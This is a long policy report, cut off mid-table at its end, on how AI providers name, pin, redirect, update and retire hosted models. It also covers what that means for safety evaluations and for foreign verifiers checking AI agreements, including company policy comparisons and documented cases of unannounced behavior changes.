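# Pinned AI model versions, public changelogs and mandatory notice of updates

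## What a model version is and why an outside inspector needs a list of them

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their most capable language models this way. They keep the weights private. These are the billions of numbers that training produces and that largely determine how a model responds. Customers can refer to a model only by name. Some names always refer to the same weights, while others refer to the provider's latest release. Providers also publish dated lists of changes and warn customers before withdrawing a model, largely on terms they set themselves.

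Pinned versions, changelogs and update notices help software developers keep their products working. Governments could use them to check whether the model in use is the one that was tested for safety. A safety test covers a particular version of a model, so a regulator or treaty partner needs a way to identify that version. A law requiring companies to announce changes in behavior might provide one, even to inspectors from another country, depending on how versions work in practice.

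### What happens when a program calls a model

A program reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), an address on the provider's servers that accepts requests in a set format. Each request contains the input text, the name of a model and some optional settings. The provider's software runs the text through the weights that the name currently refers to. It returns the answer with metadata, which may include the name of the model that produced it.

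The answer depends on both the weights and the serving stack around them: the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text), safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, a router that sends each request to one of several models, sampling settings that control how random the choice of each word is, tools such as web search, and the software that runs the computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, also lists memory, rate limits, personalization and the databases from which a system retrieves facts.

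The same model weights can behave differently depending on who hosts them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of disclosure at nine AI developers and seven hosting companies, gives the example of GPT-5 models on Microsoft's Azure service, which by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. Numerical precision can also vary. Together AI, a hosting company, serves one of OpenAI's openly released models in a four-bit number format and publishes that fact, while its competitor Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. "Version" can mean the weights alone or the weights plus the system that serves them, so a promise about the weights does not cover the rest of the system.

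### Names and what they point to

A *snapshot* is one fixed set of weights that the developer released at one moment. A *pinned identifier* is an API name that the provider says will always refer to the same snapshot. An *alias* is an API name that the provider can point at a different snapshot.

You can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a pinned identifier. In Anthropic's developer documentation page *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned identifier, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only an undated name for that model.

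A *redirect* sends requests for one named model to a different model. Customers who use an alias should expect the model behind it to change, but a redirect can also affect customers who thought they had chosen a particular model. Groq, for example, automatically redirects requests for some older model names to newer variants, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A provider that retires a model can instead refuse further requests, which breaks the customer's product but alerts the customer to the change.

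Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a help line on a model called heron-latest. On Monday a customer asks whether a certain painkiller is safe with blood thinners, and the model tells her to speak to a pharmacist first. Overnight, the provider points heron-latest to a newer snapshot. On Tuesday another customer types the same question. The pharmacy's program sends the same text, settings and model name as before, but this time the model recommends a dose.

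The pharmacy could have protected itself against that by asking for a pinned identifier, say heron-2-november. It could also have logged the field that names the model in each response. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, returns the concrete model in that field even when the customer asked for an alias, so that customers can spot a switch. But if the provider had left the weights alone on Monday night and loosened a safety classifier, the answer could have changed even though the pinned identifier still led to the November weights and the field showed nothing unusual. Anthropic warns customers that its router, classifiers and sampling logic can change while a model's name and weights stay the same, and that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. Customers also have to trust the provider to fill in the field accurately. Abraham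 and Bucknall found no public mechanism at any of the nine developers for checking that the system behind a name is the one the provider evaluated.

A *silent update* is a change that materially alters behavior without the provider publicly tying it to a named version and a date. The loosened classifier would count as one, even though the model's weights did not change. If the provider had published the new snapshot's name and the date heron-latest switched to it, that switch would not be a silent update, even if it was unwelcome to the pharmacy.

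### Notice of retirement and notice of change

Providers record some of these events in a *changelog*, a dated public list of changes to their models and services. In an entry for October 7, 2026, OpenAI recorded that it had updated the snapshot behind the name chat-latest.

Besides the changelog, customers may receive two kinds of warning, both often called "notice." A *retirement notice* is a warning that a model will stop being available on a given date. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 would shut down on December 11. An *update notice* is a statement that the behavior of a model in service will change or has changed. On a single page of its documentation, Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it withdraws a preview model and at least two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name.

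A retirement notice gives customers time to move to another model before the old one disappears, but it doesn't show whether the old model will behave the same way until then. A company could give six months' notice of every retirement, keep to every date, and still adjust its safety classifiers every week without telling anyone. An inspector can use retirement notices to see when to take an entry off the list of things to check, but needs update notices to know when there is something new to check.

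Any duty to give notice of updates also needs a *trigger*, the condition that makes a change large enough to require notice or a new evaluation. Companies make many small adjustments that don't each need a public announcement. How large a change should count is unsettled. Financial auditors have established thresholds for material errors, but Brundage and colleagues point out that AI has no comparable agreement on how much a capability must change to prompt a new certification.

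### What a safety evaluation is evidence about

In a safety evaluation, testers measure things like whether a model will help someone build a weapon, or how often it refuses requests it should refuse. The results are evidence about the weights and serving stack they tested, as they were on that date. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a study of software that guesses whether a speaker is a child, notes that a provider can replace the model behind an address without notice. It concludes that companies building on hosted models should name the address and test date in any claim of compliance, and repeat the test on a schedule.

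Researchers face the same limit. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), a study of language understanding in safety-critical settings, recorded the model name in each request but no permanent identifier for the snapshot that answered. The paper therefore describes its results as reproducible for the recorded names and prompts, but makes no guarantee about the model behind them.

Successive versions of a model are probably often similar enough that a test of one is decent evidence about the next, but some changes that look small matter a great deal. Brundage and colleagues give three examples of changes that can materially alter how easily people misuse a system, even when its weights stay the same: enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter's threshold, and changing the routing rules for some users at some times of day. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects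 within days or weeks.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after an update, testers can often reuse their task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the system, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs if the tested build has changed materially. How much they retest should depend partly on how opaque the change is. This is reasonable advice for testers who know what changed. An outsider who knows only that something changed has to retest broadly, and one who doesn't know about the update will keep relying on the old result.

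### Why this weighs more on a foreign verifier

A *foreign verifier* is a government body or agreed inspector from outside the developer's country that checks safety claims about the developer's models. If two rival states agreed that neither would release a powerful model before it had passed certain tests, each would want to check the other's models but would have reasons to keep the other's inspectors out of its own companies.

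Access makes a large difference to what an inspector can conclude. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance:

- At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They use API access to several versions, can switch safety classifiers on and off, and take most of the company's statements on trust.
- At the second, they interview staff, read internal records and confirm that the model they examined is the one in service.
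- The third brings years of continuous monitoring and full access to the models.
- The fourth, which the authors call "treaty-grade," adds tamper-evident logs and inspections of premises at short notice, with the aim of catching deliberate deception.

In January 2026 they judged the fourth level infeasible for the time being. A domestic regulator with legal powers might move up through the levels, but a foreign verifier with only an ordinary customer account would not reach even the first, because ordinary customers cannot switch off the classifiers.

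Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, begin their account of cross-border evaluation with this same difficulty of how an evaluator can be confident that the model under test is the model of interest. They note that developers often modify a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it. A company and a friendly testing institute can rely on goodwill. External evaluations have rested almost entirely on such trust, they observe, but rival governments cannot assume it.

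Besides using a list of versions, a verifier could check that a served model is the one that was inspected by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the weights. It could also use hardware attestation, in which a secure chip signs a record of the model it runs, as in *Attestable Audits* (2025), or repeat a random sample of tests through the public API.

### Four conditions for a useful list

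A list of versions is useful to a foreign verifier with little other access if the list is complete, each entry stays fixed, there are few enough entries to check, and notice of a new version comes early enough to check it before release. These four conditions are used to judge the policies, incidents, measurements and laws that follow.

Completeness is the hardest property of a list to establish from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of AI rules into checking that declared activity complies with the rules and checking that no undeclared activity exists. A list helps only with the first, because a list alone gives no evidence of what a company left off. A developer may run preview builds for partners, variants for particular customers and research models that only its staff use, and it could leave off any of these.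 A model can also remain available elsewhere after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed the model until September 10. A list drawn only from the developer's own catalog would have dropped it 143 days too soon.

An entry stays fixed if the verifier can call the same name three months later and reach the same system. Pinned identifiers only partly ensure this, because they generally fix the weights while parts of the serving stack can still change. Replicate, another hosting company in Abraham and Bucknall's survey, uses a stronger identifier. It labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available, so an evaluator can later confirm an exact match.

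The number of versions on the list matters because checking them is slow and expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000. Ten audits a year would cost $3 million to $6 million, which a government could easily afford. A thousand would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require far more qualified auditors than exist. Partial retesting would cost less, if each notice described the change well enough for the verifier to know which tests to repeat.

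How much notice a verifier needs depends on how long these audits take. If even a basic audit takes a few weeks, a verifier with two weeks' notice cannot finish before release, and a changelog entry published on the day of the change leaves no time to check beforehand. Late notice still lets a verifier discover afterward that a company released something it should not have, but it cannot be used to enforce a rule that a model must pass a test before release.

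The conditions also conflict, in ways that depend on which changes require an entry. If every adjustment to a classifier or system prompt requires one, the list is more complete but may grow too long for anyone to check. If only a new set of weights requires one, the list stays short, but a company can greatly change how its model behaves without adding an entry.

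## What AI companies promise in their documentation

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France all publish documentation on how they name and replace hosted models, and most state how much notice they give before withdrawing one. The companies write these rules themselves and can change them at any time, so it matters when a rule was in force. The rules are generally specific about retirement, with notice periods in days or months, but vague about changes in model behavior.

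### Which names stay fixed

Anthropic makes the firmest promise about weights. As of November 24, 2026, it says in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and that an updated version gets a new ID. Anthropic has used undated names since the Claude 4.6 generation, and it describes the belief that these names point to the newest version as a common misconception.

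Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the serving stack. The company tells customers who see unexpected differences on a stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause, so customers have to notice the change themselves and guess its source. The line between "configuration," which Anthropic says it leaves alone, and "sampling logic," which it may alter, is also unclear.

A pinned snapshot can have different names on different hosts. On Amazon's hosting service, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6, and requests for some newer models need a prefix such as "us." or "global.". Claude Haiku 4.5 is claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google's cloud and claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on Anthropic's own API. A verifier who compiled a list from several hosts would have to merge these names to avoid counting the same weights more than once.

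OpenAI used to publish both an undated and a dated name for a model, such as gpt-5 and gpt-5-2025-08-07. In its *Changelog*, as of November 25, 2026, the main model families released since July have only undated names, such as gpt-5.6-sol, gpt-6-astra and gpt-6.2-sol. An undated name can be as stable as a dated one if the company promises to keep it fixed, but OpenAI's release entries contain no such promise. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models encoded images. It kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The bug may have been in the software around the weights, but image-understanding results from September 23 no longer applied to the models customers were using on September 26.

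xAI has a scheme with three kinds of name. A plain model name leads to the latest stable version, a name ending in "latest" leads to the newest version of any kind, and a name ending in a date leads to one release that xAI will not update. It recommends the moving names for most users. Mistral gives nearly the opposite advice. In Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, the company warns that an alias may expose customers to "silent updates in model behavior and pricing" and tells those who want precise control to name a specific major and minor version.

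Alibaba sells its Qwen models under a series name (qwen-max), a dated name (qwen-max-2025-01-25) and a "latest" name (qwen-max-latest). As of November 30, 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* classifies all three as "stable models." "Stable" here means that the company supports the model for commercial use, not that the model behind the name stays the same.

Alibaba tells customers which snapshot a moving name currently leads to. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-plus* describes the model of that name as functionally equivalent to qwen-plus-2025-12-01, and Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-max* pairs that name with a snapshot dated May 20, 2026. xAI offers similar information in machine-readable form. According to xAI's *Inference API*, a request for the list of models returns an "aliases" field for each one. A verifier who saved this information every day could date most alias moves to within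 a day without the company's help.

Google Cloud says in documentation from May 2026 that an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model. Its table pairs the alias gemini-2.0-flash with the version gemini-2.0-flash-001, but for the next generation it lists gemini-2.5-pro as both alias and version. If Google released a second stable version of that model, customers would apparently have no separate name for staying on the first.

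DeepSeek's main API names have given customers the least stability. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases behind the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months. Some of the newer names contain a version number, but the models behind them change too. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, which runs to November 13, 2026, the company put a retrained model behind deepseek-v4-flash on July 31. It kept the same architecture and size and repeated only the post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to follow instructions and which requests to refuse. That stage is the most likely to alter the results of a safety test. DeepSeek replaced the models behind deepseek-v4-pro on August 13 and deepseek-flash on October 17 in the same way.

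### How companies announce changes in behavior

OpenAI pointed the alias chat-latest to a new snapshot on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, and logged each change the same day. In nearly identical entries, OpenAI wrote that the alias leads to the latest model in ChatGPT and will be updated regularly, but didn't identify the new snapshot or describe how it behaves. Outsiders can therefore tell from the log when to rerun their tests, but not which tests to rerun.

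DeepSeek's entries are more informative. On December 10, 2024, DeepSeek named the new version behind deepseek-chat as V2.5-1210 and reported that its score on a mathematics benchmark had risen from 74.8% to 82.8%. The company also tends to specify where a change applies. In its July 2026 entry for V4 Flash, it noted that the chat app and website still ran the old model. DeepSeek tied each of these updates to a named version and a date, so they were not silent. But customers who kept using deepseek-chat could not stay on the old version. The figures also mostly cover coding, mathematics and other skills, so a safety inspector can't use them to determine whether the model refuses more or fewer dangerous requests.

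All of these entries appeared on the day of the change. Among the seven companies' rules described here, only Google's include a fixed period of advance notice for alias moves, which is an email warning two weeks before a "latest" name changes. The usefulness of that warning depends on whether the new model is already public. Google's changelog, as of October 25, 2026, records that the company moved gemini-flash-latest and gemini-pro-latest on January 21, 2026. The new models had been available under their own names for 35 and 64 days, so anyone could have tested them before the switch. On May 19, Google moved gemini-flash-latest again, to a model it released the same day. Two weeks' warning of that move would have given customers the date but no public model to test.

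Companies sometimes log changes to the serving stack. In an August 28, 2026 entry in its *Release Notes*, xAI reported that the default quality setting for its image model grok-imagine-image-2.0 had moved from medium to automatic, which currently means low quality for new images. Customers who had never changed the setting therefore got different output from the same model name. OpenAI announced on October 30 that its agent service now compresses long conversations in the background by default, which may raise token usage. Both changes involve settings that developers can control and that affect their bills, so the companies had an obvious commercial reason to announce them. A company has less reason to announce that it has adjusted a filter's threshold.

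Other recent entries record changes that make repeat testing harder. Developers have long been able to set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, and testers often set it to zero so that repeated runs differ less. Google deprecated this setting and two related ones in July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September without support for custom temperatures, and Anthropic removed the settings from the version of its API dated October 21. A verifier who can't turn the randomness down needs more samples to tell a real change from chance.

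### How much warning comes before retirement

In its policy as of November 18, 2026, OpenAI sets the minimum notice it gives before retiring a model by class of model. Generally available models get at least six months. Image generators and specialized variants, such as those for coding or deep research, get at least three. Preview models may get much less, and OpenAI gives two weeks as an example. It can shorten any of these periods when safety or compliance concerns require it. This exception is sensible, because a company shouldn't keep serving a dangerous model for six months just to keep a promise, but it also means that the versions of most interest to a safety inspector could be withdrawn the fastest.

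OpenAI emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire and publishes the shutdown date in its documentation. The date can also appear in OpenAI's machine-readable list of models, in an optional field called shutdown_date, so a verifier could track retirements automatically. But OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep a model running after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data, run until the base model shuts down, and OpenAI's public table doesn't list them individually.

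Anthropic has cut its minimum notice for retiring publicly released models from six months to 60 days. An earlier edition of its *Model Deprecations*, whose latest entry is dated September 4, 2024, promised at least six months' notice, with an exception of 60 days for the little-used Claude 1 family. It also guaranteed that each new model would stay available until a stated date at least a year away. As of December 3, 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for all publicly released models. It replaces the guarantee with a "tentative" retirement date for each active model, usually "not sooner than" a day about a year after launch.

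Anthropic probably changed its notice policy between June 30 and August 13, 2025. It gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025 and 189 days for Claude Opus 3 on June 30. On August 13, it gave 76 days for two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and its seven notices since then have ranged from 60 to 114 days. It had listed one of those Sonnet snapshots under the old terms, with availability guaranteed until June 2025. Anthropic kept the model running four months past that date, but customers who had built on it in 2024 expecting six months' notice got less than half of that.

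Alibaba Cloud has lengthened its notice period for dated snapshots. Its *Model deprecation* (2025), updated on August 25 of that year, promised 30 days' notice for dated snapshots and three months for the core version of each series. By November 2026, the company promised three months for both and 14 days for previews. Mistral AI promises six months for generally available models and one month for previews, experimental "Labs" models and other companies' models that it hosts.

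DeepSeek's changelog sets no general minimum notice period. The company gave three months' notice in April 2026 that it would discontinue the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner. On September 10, it retired V4 Flash on the same day it released V4.1 Flash, and redirected requests from the old name to the new model. The retrained version of V4 Flash had been in service for 41 days. Even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe can take longer than that, so an auditor who started on its release date might not have finished before it was retired.

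Companies may close a model to new customers well before its retirement date. Alibaba does so on the day it announces the retirement, and may then gradually lower existing users' request limits. Google Cloud blocks new access a month before retirement. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before, but said it was not retiring them. A foreign verifier that opened an account in response to a retirement notice, or to investigate an incident with an older model, might be unable to test the model even though it was still serving the public. The verifier would need to already have accounts and a record of using each model.

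Retirement dates also differ between platforms, sometimes within one company. On January 14, 2026, Google shut down text-embedding-004, a model that turns text into numbers for use in search, on its Gemini API. Its cloud platform lists the same model as available until April 1, 2027. Anthropic warns that Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for Claude on the services they manage, and it advises customers of any cloud platform to check that platform's dates instead of waiting for an email.

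In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, even after retirement, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models put to significant internal use from that date on. Anthropic says it can't keep every model publicly available because the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It also says it will interview each model before retirement and store the record, partly because models might have preferences that matter morally.

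This commitment preserves evidence for inspectors. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in Claude Sonnet 4.5 after it was retired on November 30, 2026, Anthropic should still be able to run the model. It hasn't promised to do so for an outside inspector, though it hopes to make past models public again at some point. The commitment also doesn't mention the classifiers and system prompts used with the model, so a revived model might not behave as it did in service.

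The table compares the seven companies' rules.

| Company | Names that stay fixed | Names that can move | Minimum notice of retirement | Notice of behavior change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots of older models | chat-latest | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks, by class; less for safety or compliance | Changelog entry on the day |
| Anthropic | Dated IDs, and undated IDs since Claude 4.6 | Short names of older models | 60 days | New ID for new weights; no set period for the serving stack |
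| Google | Numbered versions, until Google retires or redirects them | "Latest" names and auto-updated aliases | 2 weeks for previews | 2 weeks by email before a "latest" name moves |
| DeepSeek | None of its main API names | deepseek-flash, deepseek-v4-pro | No general minimum in its log | Changelog entry on the day, with benchmark scores |
| Alibaba Cloud | Dated snapshots | Series names and "latest" names | 3 months; 14 days for previews | No period in its retirement policy; model pages name the current snapshot |
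| Mistral AI | Major and minor version numbers | "Latest" and major-version aliases | 6 months; 1 month for previews | Changelog entry on the day |
| xAI | Dated names | Plain names and "latest" names | None given with its naming rules | None given with its naming rules |

Mistral also keeps a register that looks more like the list a verifier would want. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0* lists one family of models, with each entry's release date, status and any retirement date. It labels version 3.0 a base model, 3.1 an "update" and 3.5 a "model version." These labels roughly classify the size of each change, but the register covers only the models, not the filters or prompts around them.

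### What two surveys of disclosure found

Two research teams have systematically scored companies' documentation. Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to measure what companies disclose about changes to models after release. It has 29 questions in seven groups: versioning, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement, the link between safety evaluations and versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and used four further questions for seven hosting companies.

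One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. The rubric was final before scoring began, and each score is supported by a source, an access date and a quoted passage. The evidence has more than 270 entries in total. A co-author checked whether it justified the scores but did not rescore the companies. When every company scored zero on a question, the team searched for counterexamples in documentation, archived pages and the appendices of safety reports. These checks make outright errors less likely, but a second rater might still have scored some questions differently.

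The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points with 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest with 8. These totals matter less to a verifier than the individual questions, because a company can earn points for formally defining "deprecated" or publishing a list of models while giving no way to connect a test to a version. On naming, changelogs and testing, the results were:

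- All nine companies use version numbers or dates in their model names, but only five document a way to pin a snapshot, and two publish a central map from aliases to snapshots.
- Eight have a changelog. Three describe changes in the behavior of existing versions, and two flag changes relevant to safety.
- None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is running.
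- Seven publish numerical safety results, but none lets an outsider trace an API response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives scores for systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the company's API offered gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't state which evaluated system corresponds to that name, so an auditor who calls the API can't tell which scores apply. Anthropic came closest to linking its scores to a specific released model. Its safety report for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, whose ID customers can call. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest result from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is a cautious way to estimate risk, but a verifier who got a lower figure from the released model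 would not have found a discrepancy.

Abraham and Bucknall mistakenly give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias that leads to a dated snapshot. Anthropic says that this ID is itself the snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall treat IDs of that generation as fixed when they credit the company for naming what it evaluated. They also give the number of companies that document behavior changes as four in one sentence and three in the score. Neither mistake changes the overall picture, but the first shows that specialists can misread a naming scheme even with the documentation in front of them. Inspectors working from a foreign catalog may well make similar mistakes.

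The Scorecard also covers companies' terms of service, which could stop a verifier from testing at all. By a broad count, six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking. Cohere prohibits it explicitly, while the other five have clauses against building competing products that a company could interpret as covering benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall cite a July 2025 case in which Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. A government inspector is not a competitor in the ordinary sense, but one from a rival state that backs its own AI companies might struggle to argue that the clause doesn't apply. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing in the public interest.

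The other survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), is older and broader. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, on topics from training data to whistleblower protection. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the team gathered information on the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item independently. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of items and discussed the rest.

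Two of the questions concern versions. All 13 companies got credit for publishing a change log, but six got none for a protocol on versioning and deprecation: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Wan and colleagues note that customers of those companies may find it hard to understand a new launch or to be sure they are using the right version. Mistral and xAI now publish the naming rules described above, so their results may be out of date.

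The perfect score on change logs means only that every company has one, and a page that lists only launches and prices can pass. The Scorecard assessed what the logs contain, and most companies did badly. A law that only required a public changelog would therefore have changed nothing at these 13 companies.

The Index also gives some indication of how durable voluntary disclosure is. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the questions became stricter, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though both release model weights openly. Open weights let a verifier keep a copy of the model, which no naming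 policy can do, but they don't show that the company's own API serves the same model.

### Which promises an outsider can check

A retirement promise is easy to check by comparing the dates of the notice and the shutdown. Anthropic's eight notices since August 2025 all met its 60-day minimum, two of them with exactly 60 days. OpenAI has been less consistent. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027. Under its policy, generally available models get six months' notice and specialized variants get three, and neither model resembles its examples of specialized variants. OpenAI may classify them differently, but it doesn't explain the shorter period. It also gave six months' notice for a coding variant that was entitled to only three.

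Google announced on February 26, 2026 that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9, 11 days later. It now promises two weeks' notice, but it may have made that promise after this announcement. Its later notices for previews mostly ran from 15 to 32 days. On September 29, Mistral AI logged the deprecation of OCR 4.0, a document-reading model, with retirement set for the next day. The shortest notice period in its policy is one month, so Mistral either had already warned customers another way or missed its own minimum. Alibaba says on its policy page that it published no dedicated announcement for the models it retired on March 30, 2026.

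Rules about aliases can also be partly checked. Mistral's policy is to switch an alias to a newer model once that model is generally available, but in July 2026 it moved two aliases to OCR 4.1 on the day of release, 46 days before it declared the model generally available. Alibaba's "latest" names don't always point to the newest model. In Alibaba Cloud's *[Model Studio] Notice on the Decommissioning of Selected Historical Snapshot Models*, the company withdrew qwen-max-latest and a January 2025 snapshot as part of a batch of old models. None of these lapses is grave, and customers could probably work around most of them, but they concern the promises that are easiest to verify, and the companies published the evidence themselves.

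Outsiders can't tell from the documentation whether a company has kept its promise that a pinned identifier always leads to the same weights. If Anthropic replaced the weights behind claude-sonnet-4-6 tonight, its documentation and the model name in each API response could stay the same. There is no reason to suspect that it has done this, and a company that did would risk losing the trust of customers who depend on stable behavior. Companies often make no such promise about classifiers and routers, which they reserve the freedom to change. To find out whether the behavior behind a name has changed, outsiders must measure the model's answers over time or wait for the company to admit a change.

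## Cases in which behavior changed without a new version or advance notice

Customers have caught some of these changes, and companies have admitted to others. In several cases the provider redirected an old model name to a different model. In others it retrained the model behind a product name, or changed the serving stack but not the weights.

### Redirected names

Google released the preview model gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on April 4, 2025. On May 6, it released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 and started sending requests for the March name to the new version. Kilpatrick (2025) announced the switch that day in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* and told developers that they didn't need to do anything to get the improved model. Google also recorded the switch in its changelog, but had given no warning there. The update wasn't silent, since Google named both versions and the date, but many customers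 had taken the March name for a pinned identifier because it ended in a date.

Some developers took weeks to find out that Google had replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the May version. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a customer who had received an email about the end of the May version asked why Google was withdrawing it before the March version, which they said their team was still using. Another user replied that the March model had gone weeks earlier. In another thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer described requesting the March model and getting answers labeled with the May one. The answers were cut short, and the developer had spent hours looking for a fault in their own code.

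Gemini app users got even less information. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into ‘preview’* (2025), the label in the app's menu changed that week from "experimental" to "preview," with no date or version number beyond 2.5.

Developers complained that the May model was more agreeable and worse with long inputs. Most of those who posted were fans of the March model, so they weren't a fair sample, and at least one thought the new version followed instructions better. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* also notes that a public benchmark of how well models remember long stories had given the March model about 90% on inputs of 120,000 tokens (word fragments). After the redirect, the benchmark listed nearly identical scores for the March and May names, while an experimental name that still led to the March weights kept its higher score. The testers had probably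 called the March name and measured the May model. If so, the benchmark listed the May model's results as the March model's, even though the testers had used a name that included a date.

The redirect also coincided with a change in what the model refused to discuss. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes the experience of Jack Darcy, an Australian developer whose software helps survivors of sexual violence turn their accounts into reports for legal use. After the update, the model blocked such material even when developers had set Google's safety filters to allow it. Therapists, social workers and government agencies used the software, and Darcy heard that it had cut clients off in the middle of intake interviews. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but gave no cause, so it's unclear whether the new weights or a changed filter was responsible. Either way,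 an inspector who measured refusals under the March name could have got different results on Monday and Wednesday.

Customers then sent the same prompts to both names on Vertex AI, Google's separate cloud platform, with randomness set to the minimum. They compared the text of the answers, their length, and the token probabilities. The two names produced clearly different outputs, which suggests that Vertex was still serving the March model. For a time, the same dated name apparently led to different models on Google's two platforms. The test was informal and the customers published no data, but the result is consistent with the model names that the two services returned.

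Google said the May version was better at coding and fixed errors developers had complained about. It had labeled both versions as previews, which carry weaker promises than finished products. According to the forum thread, Google soon paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro because of high demand, which removed the experimental name, the last way to reach the March model on that API. According to the thread's title, Google formally replied after eight days. A participant later wrote that the company still hadn't clarified whether developers could rely on dated names.

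Google gave more warning of the next redirect, announcing in a changelog entry for June 5 that the May name would lead to the finished model, gemini-2.5-pro, from June 26. On June 26 it also redirected the March name, which had now led to three different models in twelve weeks. A paying customer who noticed a drop in quality still had to ask, in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, and was referred to the changelog. Google scheduled the final shutdown of both names for December 2, 2025. A list of models compiled from working API names would have included the March model for almost seven months after the API stopped serving it.

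In March 2026, Google retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the forum thread under Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer pointed out that Google had given 11 days' notice, although its documentation promised two weeks for previews, and asked it to wait until March 12. Google went ahead on March 9. Others objected that the new model was worse at fiction or at Japanese, or that it was so overloaded they couldn't reach it.

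The notice didn't mention a redirect. A reply, apparently from Google's staff, told customers that calls to the old name would return an error after the shutdown. According to the changelog, the name instead pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so developers waiting for an error would not have seen one. The notice also announced that a "latest" alias would move on March 6, but the changelog has no entry for that move.

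These models were previews, but on October 8, 2026, Google did the same to two generally available models and announced it that day. It began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released on August 13, to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Google tells developers in its documentation that most finished products should use a specific stable model because these "usually don't change," and gives gemini-3.5-flash as the example.

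Google has since often used redirects to retire models. The table combines Google's changelog with Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of the changelog with entries up to December 3, 2026.

| Name that customers requested | Released | Redirected to | Date of redirect | Warning in the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | April 4, 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | May 6, 2025 | None |
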